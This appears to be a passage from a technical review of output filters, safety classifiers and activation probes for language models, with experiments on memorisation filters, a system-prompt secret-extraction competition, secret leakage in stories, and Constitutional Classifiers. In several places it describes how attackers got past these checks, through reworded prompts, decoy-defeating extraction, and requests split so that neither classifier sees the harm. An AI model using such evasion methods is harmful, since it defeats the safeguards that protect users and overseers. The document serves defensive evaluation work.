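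The models still produced much of the text in slightly altered form. The researchers measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared short word sequences, and treated anything above 0.75 as memorised. With the filter on, average similarity to the original stayed near 0.6 for models of every size. The researchers also found that some passages below the threshold were clearly memorised. In the worst failures, the filter had changed only about one token in ten. The models got around the filter without being instructed to, because when it blocked the exact continuation, the next most probable one was often a close variant.

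Later work gives a better estimate of how much exact matching misses. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that a model continues a training passage exactly, and a lower bound on the probability that it does so with at most a few edits. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested were extractable exactly and 2.57% with at most a few edits, so exact matching would miss at least 45% of the extractable passages. Some passages in their experiments had no measurable chance of being reproduced exactly but a more than 85% chance of being reproduced with at most a few edits.

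To measure the effect on legitimate use, Ippolito and colleagues counted the reference answers in standard language tests that contained a sequence MemFree would block. The share was about 1% for short factual answers, 87% for summaries of scientific papers and 89% for summaries of US bills. These are worst cases, because a model can give a correct answer in different words. Many of the blocks were also false matches. Only 1.4% of the individual sequences in the scientific summaries matched, and the Bloom filter wrongly matches about 1% of sequences anyway. In a Russian test, however, 43% of the sequences matched. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so a ten-token sequence may be just a common phrase.

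Zhang and colleagues compared MemFree with their own method, which searches the finished answer for copied passages and asks a language model to rewrite them. The method repeats this until no long copy remains, or refuses to answer if rewriting fails. They tested both methods on two sets of news articles, measuring the longest match between any answer and the original article, and the model's score on factual questions.

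| Method | Longest match, in characters (first set / second set) | Score on factual questions (first set / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 / 314 | 47.9% / 27.7% |
| MemFree | 73 / 164 | 45.0% / 25.8% |
| Search and rewrite | 54 / 50 | 47.8% / 27.7% |

MemFree reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the fact that MemFree always blocks names of people and organisations that are long enough to match, while their rewriting method can leave them in place. Rewriting adds delay, because the application has to wait for a complete answer and then for at least one more model run whenever it finds a long copied passage.

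### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, was an early commercial product with this kind of filter. In June 2022, GitHub gave users the option to block suggestions that matched 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring whitespace, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter that year with blocking switched on. When they gave Copilot the opening of a famous function in its original form, the filter stopped it from completing the function. After they made small, plausible changes to the style of the prompt, Copilot produced the whole function in the altered style. It also produced near-copies of other public code from unaltered prompts. Some of these differed from the original only in a way that GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored. GitHub had not published the exact algorithm, but the researchers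 suggested a technical explanation and a way to verify it. They reported examples but no bypass rate, and informed GitHub and OpenAI before publishing.

GitHub (2023) later announced an alternative to blocking that lists the repositories where matching code appears, with their licences, because many developers had asked to see this. The current documentation describes a comparison much like the original one. Copilot checks each suggestion and its surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub, and either discards a match or shows where it comes from. The filter can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, and it does not search private repositories or code stored elsewhere. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, so the filter can't wrongly block more than that share.

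Blocking does not cover all of Copilot's newer products. In February 2026, GitHub connected the matching system to its coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent highlights matching code in its session logs but does not block it, even if the customer has chosen blocking. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents says that blocking also does not apply to its command-line tool or to Spark, which builds whole applications. Spark does not show where the matching code came from either.

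When a user accepts a suggestion in a code editor, the log records the time, the file and position where the code was inserted, the licence if known, and the address of each matching file. GitHub says users can test the feature by having Copilot write a common programming exercise and checking the log for the entry. But Copilot produces these references only where the user has allowed matches or the product cannot block them. A user who blocks matches gets no such reference for a discarded suggestion, and so has less information for judging whether the filter was wrong to discard it.

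### A competition over a six-character secret

Copilot's filter deals mostly with users who aren't trying to defeat it, but a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning tested filters against people who were. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) reports that 163 teams registered. In the first phase, teams built defences to protect a random code of six letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. In the second, they tried to extract the codes that other teams were protecting.

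A defence could have three parts, each limited to 512 characters: extra instructions in the system prompt, a short program that edited the answer, and instructions for a language model to edit or reject the answer (a model filter). To rule out defences that refused everything, the organisers tested each one on questions from two standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and reviewed it by hand. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

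Attackers broke all 44 defences in the competition, but the bypass rate depends on what is counted. It was 4% per conversation (5,461 of the 137,063 recorded conversations led to a correct code), 51% per pairing of attacking team and defence (65 teams succeeded at least once in 610 of 1,186 pairings), and 100% per defence. Lucky guesses don't explain these results, because there are about 57 billion possible codes and a team had ten guesses at each secret code.

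All three winning teams put decoy codes in the system prompt for the model to reveal instead of the real one, and used a program that removed the real code and some altered versions of it. One team's pattern filter caught copies with changed capitals or a missing character, and another's caught the code in several standard encodings.

Two of the winners also changed the capitalisation of the whole answer. The codes were case-sensitive, so an attacker who received one entirely in capitals still had to work out which letters should be lowercase. A typical code contained five letters, which gave 32 possible capitalisations, and the attacker had ten guesses. One team had its model filter restore normal capitalisation afterwards to keep the text readable. It used the filter only for this, because more complex instructions often led to unwanted edits. The second team also had its model filter refuse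 suspicious answers, but did not rely on this much. The third had no model filter. The winners got most of their protection from simple programs and deception, and little from a second model's judgement.

A filter can also help an attacker. Some defences responded differently when an answer contained the exact code, which let attackers confirm a code without using one of their ten guesses. An operator can reduce this risk by making a blocked answer look like an ordinary refusal, but that makes it harder for legitimate users to find out what happened.

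These figures come from 2023 models and a code much shorter than the clinic's key. It is unclear whether newer models would do better. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2. One winning team thought this was because GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions, so once it cooperated with an attacker, it could also follow more complicated ones. Llama 2 gave the code away more readily but usually changed it only slightly, so a pattern filter could catch it. This supports the point, from the impossibility proofs about re-expressed text, that a filter on answers alone becomes weaker as the model gets better at transforming what it writes.

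### Leaks in which the string never appears

In the competition, attackers had to make the model disclose the code in some form. Experiments from 2026 show that a secret can also influence a model's text when nobody has asked for the secret and the model doesn't disclose it.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word from a set of 15, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model then wrote short stories on any subject, and none of the stories contained its secret word. A model then received two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given secret word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever story came first.

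For five of the seven models, the reader picked the right story between 64% and 79% of the time. One model with the secret "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. For the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right 42% and 45% of the time. Results reliably below chance also leak information, because anyone who knows about the tendency can reverse the answer.

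Stricter instructions mostly reversed the effect. When the researchers told the models to avoid any theme or image connected with the word, accuracy fell below 50% for all seven, though for DeepSeek V3.2 the difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.4 it fell to 9%, so a reader who always chose the other story would have been right 91% of the time. The models had avoided anything related to the word so thoroughly that the absence was noticeable. However, the stricter instructions made the word harder to name outright. Given up to 20 guesses and no list to choose from, readers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one.

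Decoys, which had worked fairly well in the competition, also helped here with Llama 4. When the researchers told it to concentrate on a different word, readers identified the real secret only 51% of the time, but the decoy 71% of the time. With Sonnet 4.6, the decoy did not reduce the real secret's influence.

The leak depends on how much freedom the task allows. Short jokes showed no leak, partly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Only Llama 4 leaked clearly in five-paragraph essays. The clinic's assistant mostly gives short factual answers, which leave less room than a story for a secret to influence them. A random key, unlike a lighthouse, also has no themes or images for a story to borrow. But *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that secret numbers also leave statistical traces in a model's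 replies to ordinary requests, even when the model refuses to disclose them.

A string filter would pass all of these texts and log no leaks, because they contain no version of the secret. Adding altered versions to the filter's list would therefore not help. The clinic can prevent such traces by keeping its key out of the model, but it can't withhold a patient's diagnosis when the assistant needs it to answer her question.

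## Experiments on classifiers that read the text

The clinic's assistant needs a patient's diagnosis to answer her questions, but no list of strings covers every way of describing a diagnosis. A text classifier scores text by its meaning. It is usually a language model that developers have trained or instructed to judge text instead of answering it.

### From a written policy to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds classifiers to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process starts from a written policy, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists restricted subjects, such as buying or purifying controlled chemicals, and permitted ones, such as common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry.

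A language model without safety training then writes questions on the subjects in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiply these examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, and add harmless text from outside contractors. Including examples of permitted subjects improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. Without them, the classifier probably gives higher scores to innocent chemistry questions, so the developers have to raise the threshold and the classifier misses more attacks.

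The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier received the prompt inside a template that ended partway through a sentence ("The dialog was"), and the probabilities it assigned to the next words gave the score. The output classifier received only the answer and produced a new score after every token, so the system could stop a harmful answer while it streamed.

Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p_t be the probability of harm that the output classifier assigns after t tokens. Training reduces the sum over t of −[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)], which penalises confident mistakes at every position. A further term keeps the model good at predicting text. If 30% of the training answers that open with advice to wear gloves are harmful, the best value of p_t after that opening is 0.3, and the classifier needs more text to tell whether a given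 answer is harmful. During training, the developers gradually replace p_t with the highest probability so far, because a single high value is enough to cut off an answer and the system cannot undo that.

Other developers skip the retraining and give the classifier the policy along with each exchange, so the operator can change a rule by editing a document. But the classifier has to work out which clauses apply, and *LPG* (2026) found that classifiers that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower. Specialised training may also add little now. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score of 90.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading classifier, and 90.3 for a general-purpose Gemma model with no such training.

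### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A classifier blocks text only when its score crosses a threshold that the developers choose. Sharma's team tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers, discarded those that exceeded any of three limits on flagging harmless text, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points and flag at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

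The choice of harmless text can greatly change a classifier's measured detection rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught between 80% and 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless set consisted of ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the set consisted of innocent questions that sound dangerous. Such questions get high scores, so keeping false positives at 1% requires a higher threshold, which lets more harmful prompts through.

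### What the 2025 classifiers caught and cost

Anthropic put security first in its initial prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. They tested it against automated attacks that sought chemical-weapons information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bypass rate was 86% for the model alone and less than 5% with the classifiers.

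That test judged complete answers, but a user who receives a streamed answer has already read part of it when the system stops it. The team therefore took 10,000 answers to attacks, of which the system had blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers were already harmful. Counting these as successful attacks raises the bypass rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

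In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's later work calls this a refusal rate of 0.38%, but the figure excludes refusals by the model itself. At the same rate, the supplier with a million exchanges would see about 3,800 more refusals.

These refusals are more common for chemistry questions. Among 1,000 real questions about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model had already refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry. An average over all users therefore understates the risk of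 a wrongful refusal for someone like a nurse who asks about organophosphates.

The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team calculated this from token counts and Anthropic's prices, so it measures computation and does not measure delay. The average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607, so the input classifier read about 97% of the tokens. The overhead would be different for an application with short prompts.

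### How soon a classifier can stop an answer

A stricter limit on false positives makes a streaming classifier slower to react. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores each token and flags an answer after two unsafe tokens in a row, on 813 unsafe answers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 84.7% of them, with a median delay of 7 tokens after the harmful part began. At 1%, the median delay was 17 tokens, or about a dozen words. That is more than enough text to disclose a diagnosis, though probably too little for instructions for a synthesis to be of much use.

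*SentGuard* (2026) scores whole sentences instead, which gives the classifier more context for each decision. Its average false positive rate on safe streamed answers was still 7.41%, far too high for a service where nearly every answer is safe.

### Why an answer can look harmless without its prompt

Suppose an insurer's agent gives the assistant a numbered list of four conditions and asks which one a patient has. The assistant replies, "The third." No output classifier, however well trained, can detect a diagnosis in those two words. An input classifier receives the list and the question but has to predict whether the assistant will answer.

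Anthropic tried to close this gap in its 2025 system by training the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers still got past both classifiers by hiding the request from the input classifier and the meaning of the answer from the output classifier.

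The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the conversation as the model generates its answer. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well for this purpose.

To compare the two systems fairly, Cunningham's team set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Per attempt, red-teamers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities in the system with the exchange classifier as in the older design. On production traffic, the newer system refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the older one. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

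Both production false-alarm rates were below the 0.1% target, but real prompts set off more false alarms than expected in Tehabsim and colleagues' test. A developer therefore has to measure the rate on the application's own traffic, because a public collection can lead to an estimate that is too high or too low.

A classifier that is also given the prompt may flag a safe answer because the question was dangerous. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out that a classifier with this flaw can look accurate on existing tests, where unsafe questions and unsafe answers usually occur together. The report's benchmark therefore pairs unsafe questions with safe refusals. If someone in distress asks the clinic's assistant about a lethal dose and it replies with a crisis line, the classifier should let that reply through.

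### Six filters on the same prompts

While Anthropic tested its own classifiers, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares six publicly available filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Four are trained classifiers: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. The fifth is o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The sixth, GradSafe, examines gradients inside a second language model, so it does more than read the text. The table gives their results on undisguised requests.

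| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |

The researchers then used ten published attack methods on seven language models and concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. This is easy to achieve with Prompt Guard among the filters, because it flagged every harmless request too. Stronger evidence comes from o3, which missed both the prompt and the answer less than 5% of the time in most combinations of attack and model. Llama Guard's results depended heavily on the attack. When GPT-4o was the target, Llama Guard missed both the prompt and the answer in 3% to 48% of cases, depending on the attack.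 These figures include attempts that the model refused, so the true bypass rates are lower.

Checking both prompts and answers helped because attacks differ in which of the two is easier to flag. For one attack on GPT-4 Turbo that disguised the request, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 77% of the answers. For another that spread the request over several turns, it flagged 96% of the prompts and 14% of the answers. The second attack succeeded only 32% of the time, so many of the answers it produced were harmless.

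Most of the false positives concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. The filters flagged requests for a poem about the Holocaust and a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, apparently because of single words. Some of the supposedly harmless requests are debatable, such as one for a thread on the most common ways people kill themselves, which many operators would want a filter to stop. The harmless requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so Llama Guard would flag much less than 6% of a clinic's ordinary traffic.

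False-positive rates can be far higher in specialised fields. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) used 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign websites is a crime, to test classifiers that had not been trained for the task. One classifier wrongly flagged 85 of the questions (36%), and another flagged 215 (90%).

Xin and colleagues give the delays in seconds in their table but quote the same numbers as milliseconds in their text. Seconds must be right, because a reasoning model cannot write out its reasoning in 7 milliseconds and a request to OpenAI's servers cannot return in less than half a millisecond. *Harmful Intent* measured 50 to 90 milliseconds for classifiers of about Llama Guard's size on a consumer graphics card, so 28 milliseconds for Llama Guard on a data-centre processor is plausible.

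The delays also depend on how the researchers ran each filter. For example, Prompt Guard has about a hundredth of Llama Guard's parameters but took eight times as long. Even so, o3 and GradSafe are too slow to check every message in a conversation. The researchers give a price only for o3, at $0.0096 per sample. Checking the supplier's million exchanges with o3 would cost $9,600, while Llama Guard would take about eight hours on one processor.

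### A critic that receives the rules for each disclosure

These filters detect subjects that are harmful whoever asks about them. Personal data needs a different test, because the same diagnosis can properly be disclosed to a patient's neurologist but not to their insurer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an output filter that receives information about who is asking in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*.

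The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases about assistants that remember earlier conversations. In one session, a user might ask the assistant to note an appointment date. In another, the user mentions a booking code, and in a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Only the combined sessions reveal the counselling. When the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling although the task does not require it.

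The researchers counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The assistant disclosed between 5.9% and 13.9% of the cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. An instruction to use as little personal data as possible reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with one memory system and hardly at all with another.

The output filter was a second language model, called a critic. It received the task, the recipient, the purpose, a description of what the recipient may have, and the names of the necessary, prohibited and disputed kinds of information, but not the secret itself. The critic could leave an answer alone, delete exact words from it, or replace it with a refusal if nothing useful would remain. Across the six memory systems, the number of answers containing a complete disclosure fell from 546 to 5.

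One case crossed the disclosure threshold only after editing, even though the critic could not add text. Deleting words may have changed the meaning of those that remained, and the language models that graded the answers may also have been inconsistent.

The benchmark gives the critic the permitted scope, so the critic only has to recognise text that falls outside it. Deciding the scope is the judgement that models make worst. Thornton and colleagues found that models often disagreed with the reference list of people allowed to read a document, because the document does not settle who may read it. In a clinic, someone would have to write the permitted scope for each kind of task and recipient.

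The researchers did not test the same critic without the scope, so the experiment cannot show how much the scope contributed. The critic was also a different model from the one that wrote the answers, and it received 24 answers to each task at once, with instructions to judge each independently. A critic in a real application would see only one answer and might find it harder to recognise the secret.

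The filter's effect on usefulness depends on the type of task. In 84 of the cases, the assistant had to complete a task and leave out unrelated personal details. Its success rate on these rose from 21.4% to 54.8% with the filter. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because deleting an unrelated detail turns a failed answer into a successful one even if the rest of the answer has not improved.

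The other 204 tasks asked only for specified content, and the filter did not help with them. Completion went from 13.6% to 12.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. Masking personal details before the assistant received them eliminated disclosure in the two memory systems where the researchers tried it, but completion of the content tasks fell much further, from at least 15.7% to at most 3.9%.

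### What an auditor can reconstruct

An operator can keep the written policy, the classifier's version, the score, the threshold and the text of each blocked exchange. An auditor can then rerun the classifier to confirm the score, apply a different threshold to past traffic, and have people read a sample of the blocked exchanges to estimate the false positive rate. A streaming classifier also records the token at which it stopped the answer. The auditor also needs a sample of the exchanges that the classifier let through, to find answers it should have blocked.

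None of this explains why an exchange got its score. The policy describes what the developers intended, but the trained classifier may behave differently. For example, Anthropic's classifiers flag a quarter of the chemistry questions in a science test, which a reader of its chemical weapons policy would not predict. An auditor can change a few words and score the text again to see whether a word such as "bomb" or "suicide" raised the score, but this takes many trials and covers one exchange at a time.

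Some newer classifiers give reasons for their verdicts. LPG is trained to give verdicts in a fixed format that refers to the policy, so a program can count how often each rule led to a block. *RealGuard* (2026) reaches its verdict without writing reasoning, but a separate decoder can produce a short explanation for an audit. Such an explanation may sound convincing without describing what determined the verdict, so an auditor would have to test it too, for instance by removing the feature it names and checking whether the verdict changes.

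People outside the company have much less information. Anthropic published its chemical-weapons policy but withheld some details of the system for security reasons, and a user whose request is refused doesn't see the score or the threshold. For the clinic, the log is also a risk because it contains the diagnoses that the filter kept from the insurer.

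## Experiments on probes that read the model's activations

Most of a text classifier's computation goes to reprocessing text that the clinic's assistant has already processed. A probe avoids this by reading the activations that the assistant's model has just computed. The clinic can use a probe only if it or its supplier runs the model, because a rented service that returns only text does not expose activations.

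### From activations to a score

The simplest probe is linear. Let x be the list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model computes for one token at one layer. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Engineers call the total, z = w·x + b, the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05. Developers learn w and b from labelled examples, penalising confident mistakes as they do when training a text classifier. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the logit measures how far the activations lie along it. A linear probe therefore works well only if harmful and harmless text differ along a single direction.

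*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends a linear probe with terms that multiply activations together, so the probe can respond to combinations of them. The probe computes the linear score first and adds further terms only while the result remains uncertain. For some models and kinds of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. By stopping early on clear cases, the extended probe kept that performance while using little more compute than the linear one.

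### One label for many tokens

A probe scores every token, but a training label usually covers a whole exchange, so developers have to decide how to combine the scores. Averaging them fails on long texts. If someone hides a harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, and the logit is 10 points higher on those 50 tokens, the average rises by less than 0.001. Taking the highest single score finds the request, but then one stray token can set off a false alarm, and this becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer.

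*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an exponential moving average to combine the probe's token scores. After each token, the new average is half the token's score plus half the old average, and the highest average reached becomes the final score. The system has to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the logits of the latest 16 tokens when training their later probe. Suppose 15 ordinary tokens each have a logit of −4 and one stray token has +20. The average is (20 − 15 × 4)/16 = −2.5, a probability of about 8%, so the stray token alone does not produce a high score. Sixteen tokens in a row at +3 give 95%. Much shorter or longer windows miss more attacks. The deployed probe uses a moving average instead because it is simpler to run.

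Training raises another difficulty. As with Anthropic's streaming text classifier, a probe trained equally on every position learns to give a harmless opening a raised score if some answers that share it turn out to be harmful. The researchers' remedy is a softmax-weighted loss, which weights the penalty at each position t by

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Take a harmful answer with an averaged logit of −4 during its opening and +3 during the instructions that follow. If we compare one position from each part, the opening gets a weight of about 0.0009 and the instructions 0.9991, so the probe pays almost nothing for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm. That suits a system in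 which one flag stops the answer. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

Kramár and colleagues score a prompt by the maximum of its rolling weighted means. Their probe gives each token a value v_j and an importance α_j, both computed from the token's activations. It calculates Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j for every run of ten tokens, and the highest result is the prompt's score. A short harmful passage can raise the score however much harmless text surrounds it.

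Developers can also avoid combining scores by asking a short question after the prompt, such as whether it is malicious, and reading the activations at the question's last token. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested a suffix of 29 tokens. Even a request to choose between the meaningless labels A and B made malicious prompts easier to separate from harmless ones. Naming the real categories improved detection further at low false positive rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues roughly estimated that processing the extra tokens takes 3% of the model's computation, compared with 0.1% for a plain probe.

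### What a probe costs

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work through an example with a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They take the model to have 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a small model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

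Anthropic's 2025 compute estimate is based on an average exchange of about 19,930 tokens. The probe needs 7.5 billion operations for the whole exchange, fewer than the small classifier needs for one token. The guarded model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to the model's computation.

These figures cover only the arithmetic, not the engineering needed to get activations to the probe. Training can also be expensive. When Kramár and colleagues included prompts of up to a million tokens in the training data, the activations no longer fit in their processors' memory and training cost 22 times as much. They designed the rolling-mean probe partly so they could train on short prompts alone.

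### Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks

Anthropic's 2025 experiments gave an early indication of how much accuracy a developer gives up by using a probe to save compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The moving-average probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt performed worse than the smallest classifier they tested, which used 0.6%.

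For the 2026 paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with a small classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None came from red-teamers whose work had gone into the training data.

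The probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks. It beat the smallest classifier and nearly matched the one built from Haiku. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers. Its ranking of the exchanges matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier is useful because an attack that gets a low score from one may get a high score from the other. When the researchers averaged the logits of the two, fewer attacks succeeded than with either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less.

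They chose the weights for these averages on the test set, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

The researchers then ran the probe on everything and called the Haiku classifier only when the probe's score crossed a threshold. This cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and cost about a hundredth as much. Anthropic's production system uses the same design.

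However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The paper doesn't say how many more. Anthropic's 2025 text classifiers already made the most mistakes on these requests. A probe might wrongly refuse the nurse with a question about organophosphates more often than a text classifier would, even though both methods refuse the same share of general traffic.

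The test also used recordings of attacks written to defeat other safeguards, and an attacker who adapts to the probe might succeed more often. It counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written something harmful, so the true bypass rate may be higher.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of prompts. They trained the probes on 3,175 prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on deliberately different prompts. Some test prompts hid an attack in software code, and their harmless counterparts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised the request. The researchers also instructed three Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The table shows some of the results.

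| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long-context attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% | 21% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe (maximum of rolling means) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% | 42% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55% | 42% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99% | 48% | 6.18% |
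| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 2% | 14% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, highest single token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0% | 4% | 21.93% |

The linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the long-context attacks. The linear probe that used a moving average missed 2%, but it flagged almost one in seven harmless long prompts. The selected probe did well on both the attacks and the harmless prompts. Part of its lead may come from a weak baseline. On other tasks, the researchers found that their training set-up suited larger probes and that an earlier team's linear probes did much better than theirs.

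Disguised attacks succeeded 42% of the time against the probe and 21% of the time against Flash. The researchers call this test adaptive red-teaming, but the attacking model had one try at each request and received no feedback. In earlier trials with up to ten tries, learning from feedback worked no better than repeating the first try. An attacker who can try again should succeed more often against both the probe and Flash.

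The weighted error is an average of nine error rates. The paper's formula gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. But the published averages match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be a little over 4% and Flash's a little over 3%, so Flash would still have the lower error.

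A variant of the selected probe had an error of 2.50%, which beats only Flash Lite among the language models, although the paper states at one point that the variant outperforms all of them. The ranking depends on how the errors are weighted. When missed attacks were given a fifth of their usual weight, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and the best language model's was 0.94%. At the thresholds chosen for those weights, the probe missed 70% of the disguised attacks.

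Small differences between these averages mean little. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, and another 100 starting points could produce a best probe with a noticeably different error. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found a probe with an error of 2.53%, which was not reliably better than the selected one.

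The comparison is also limited because the Gemini classifiers return only a verdict, so nobody can set them to the probe's false positive rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) instead uses three language models to score each part of an agent's work from 0 to 100. Many parts receive the same score, so lowering the threshold by one point can raise the false positive rate above the intended level. A probe's score varies continuously, which lets an operator set the rate more precisely.

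### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

An operator can reduce costs by using the language model only when the probe is uncertain. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision. If the probe costs C₁ per prompt, Flash costs C₂, and a share f of prompts goes to Flash, the average cost per prompt is C₁ + f·C₂. Since C₁ is tiny, the average cost is roughly proportional to f.

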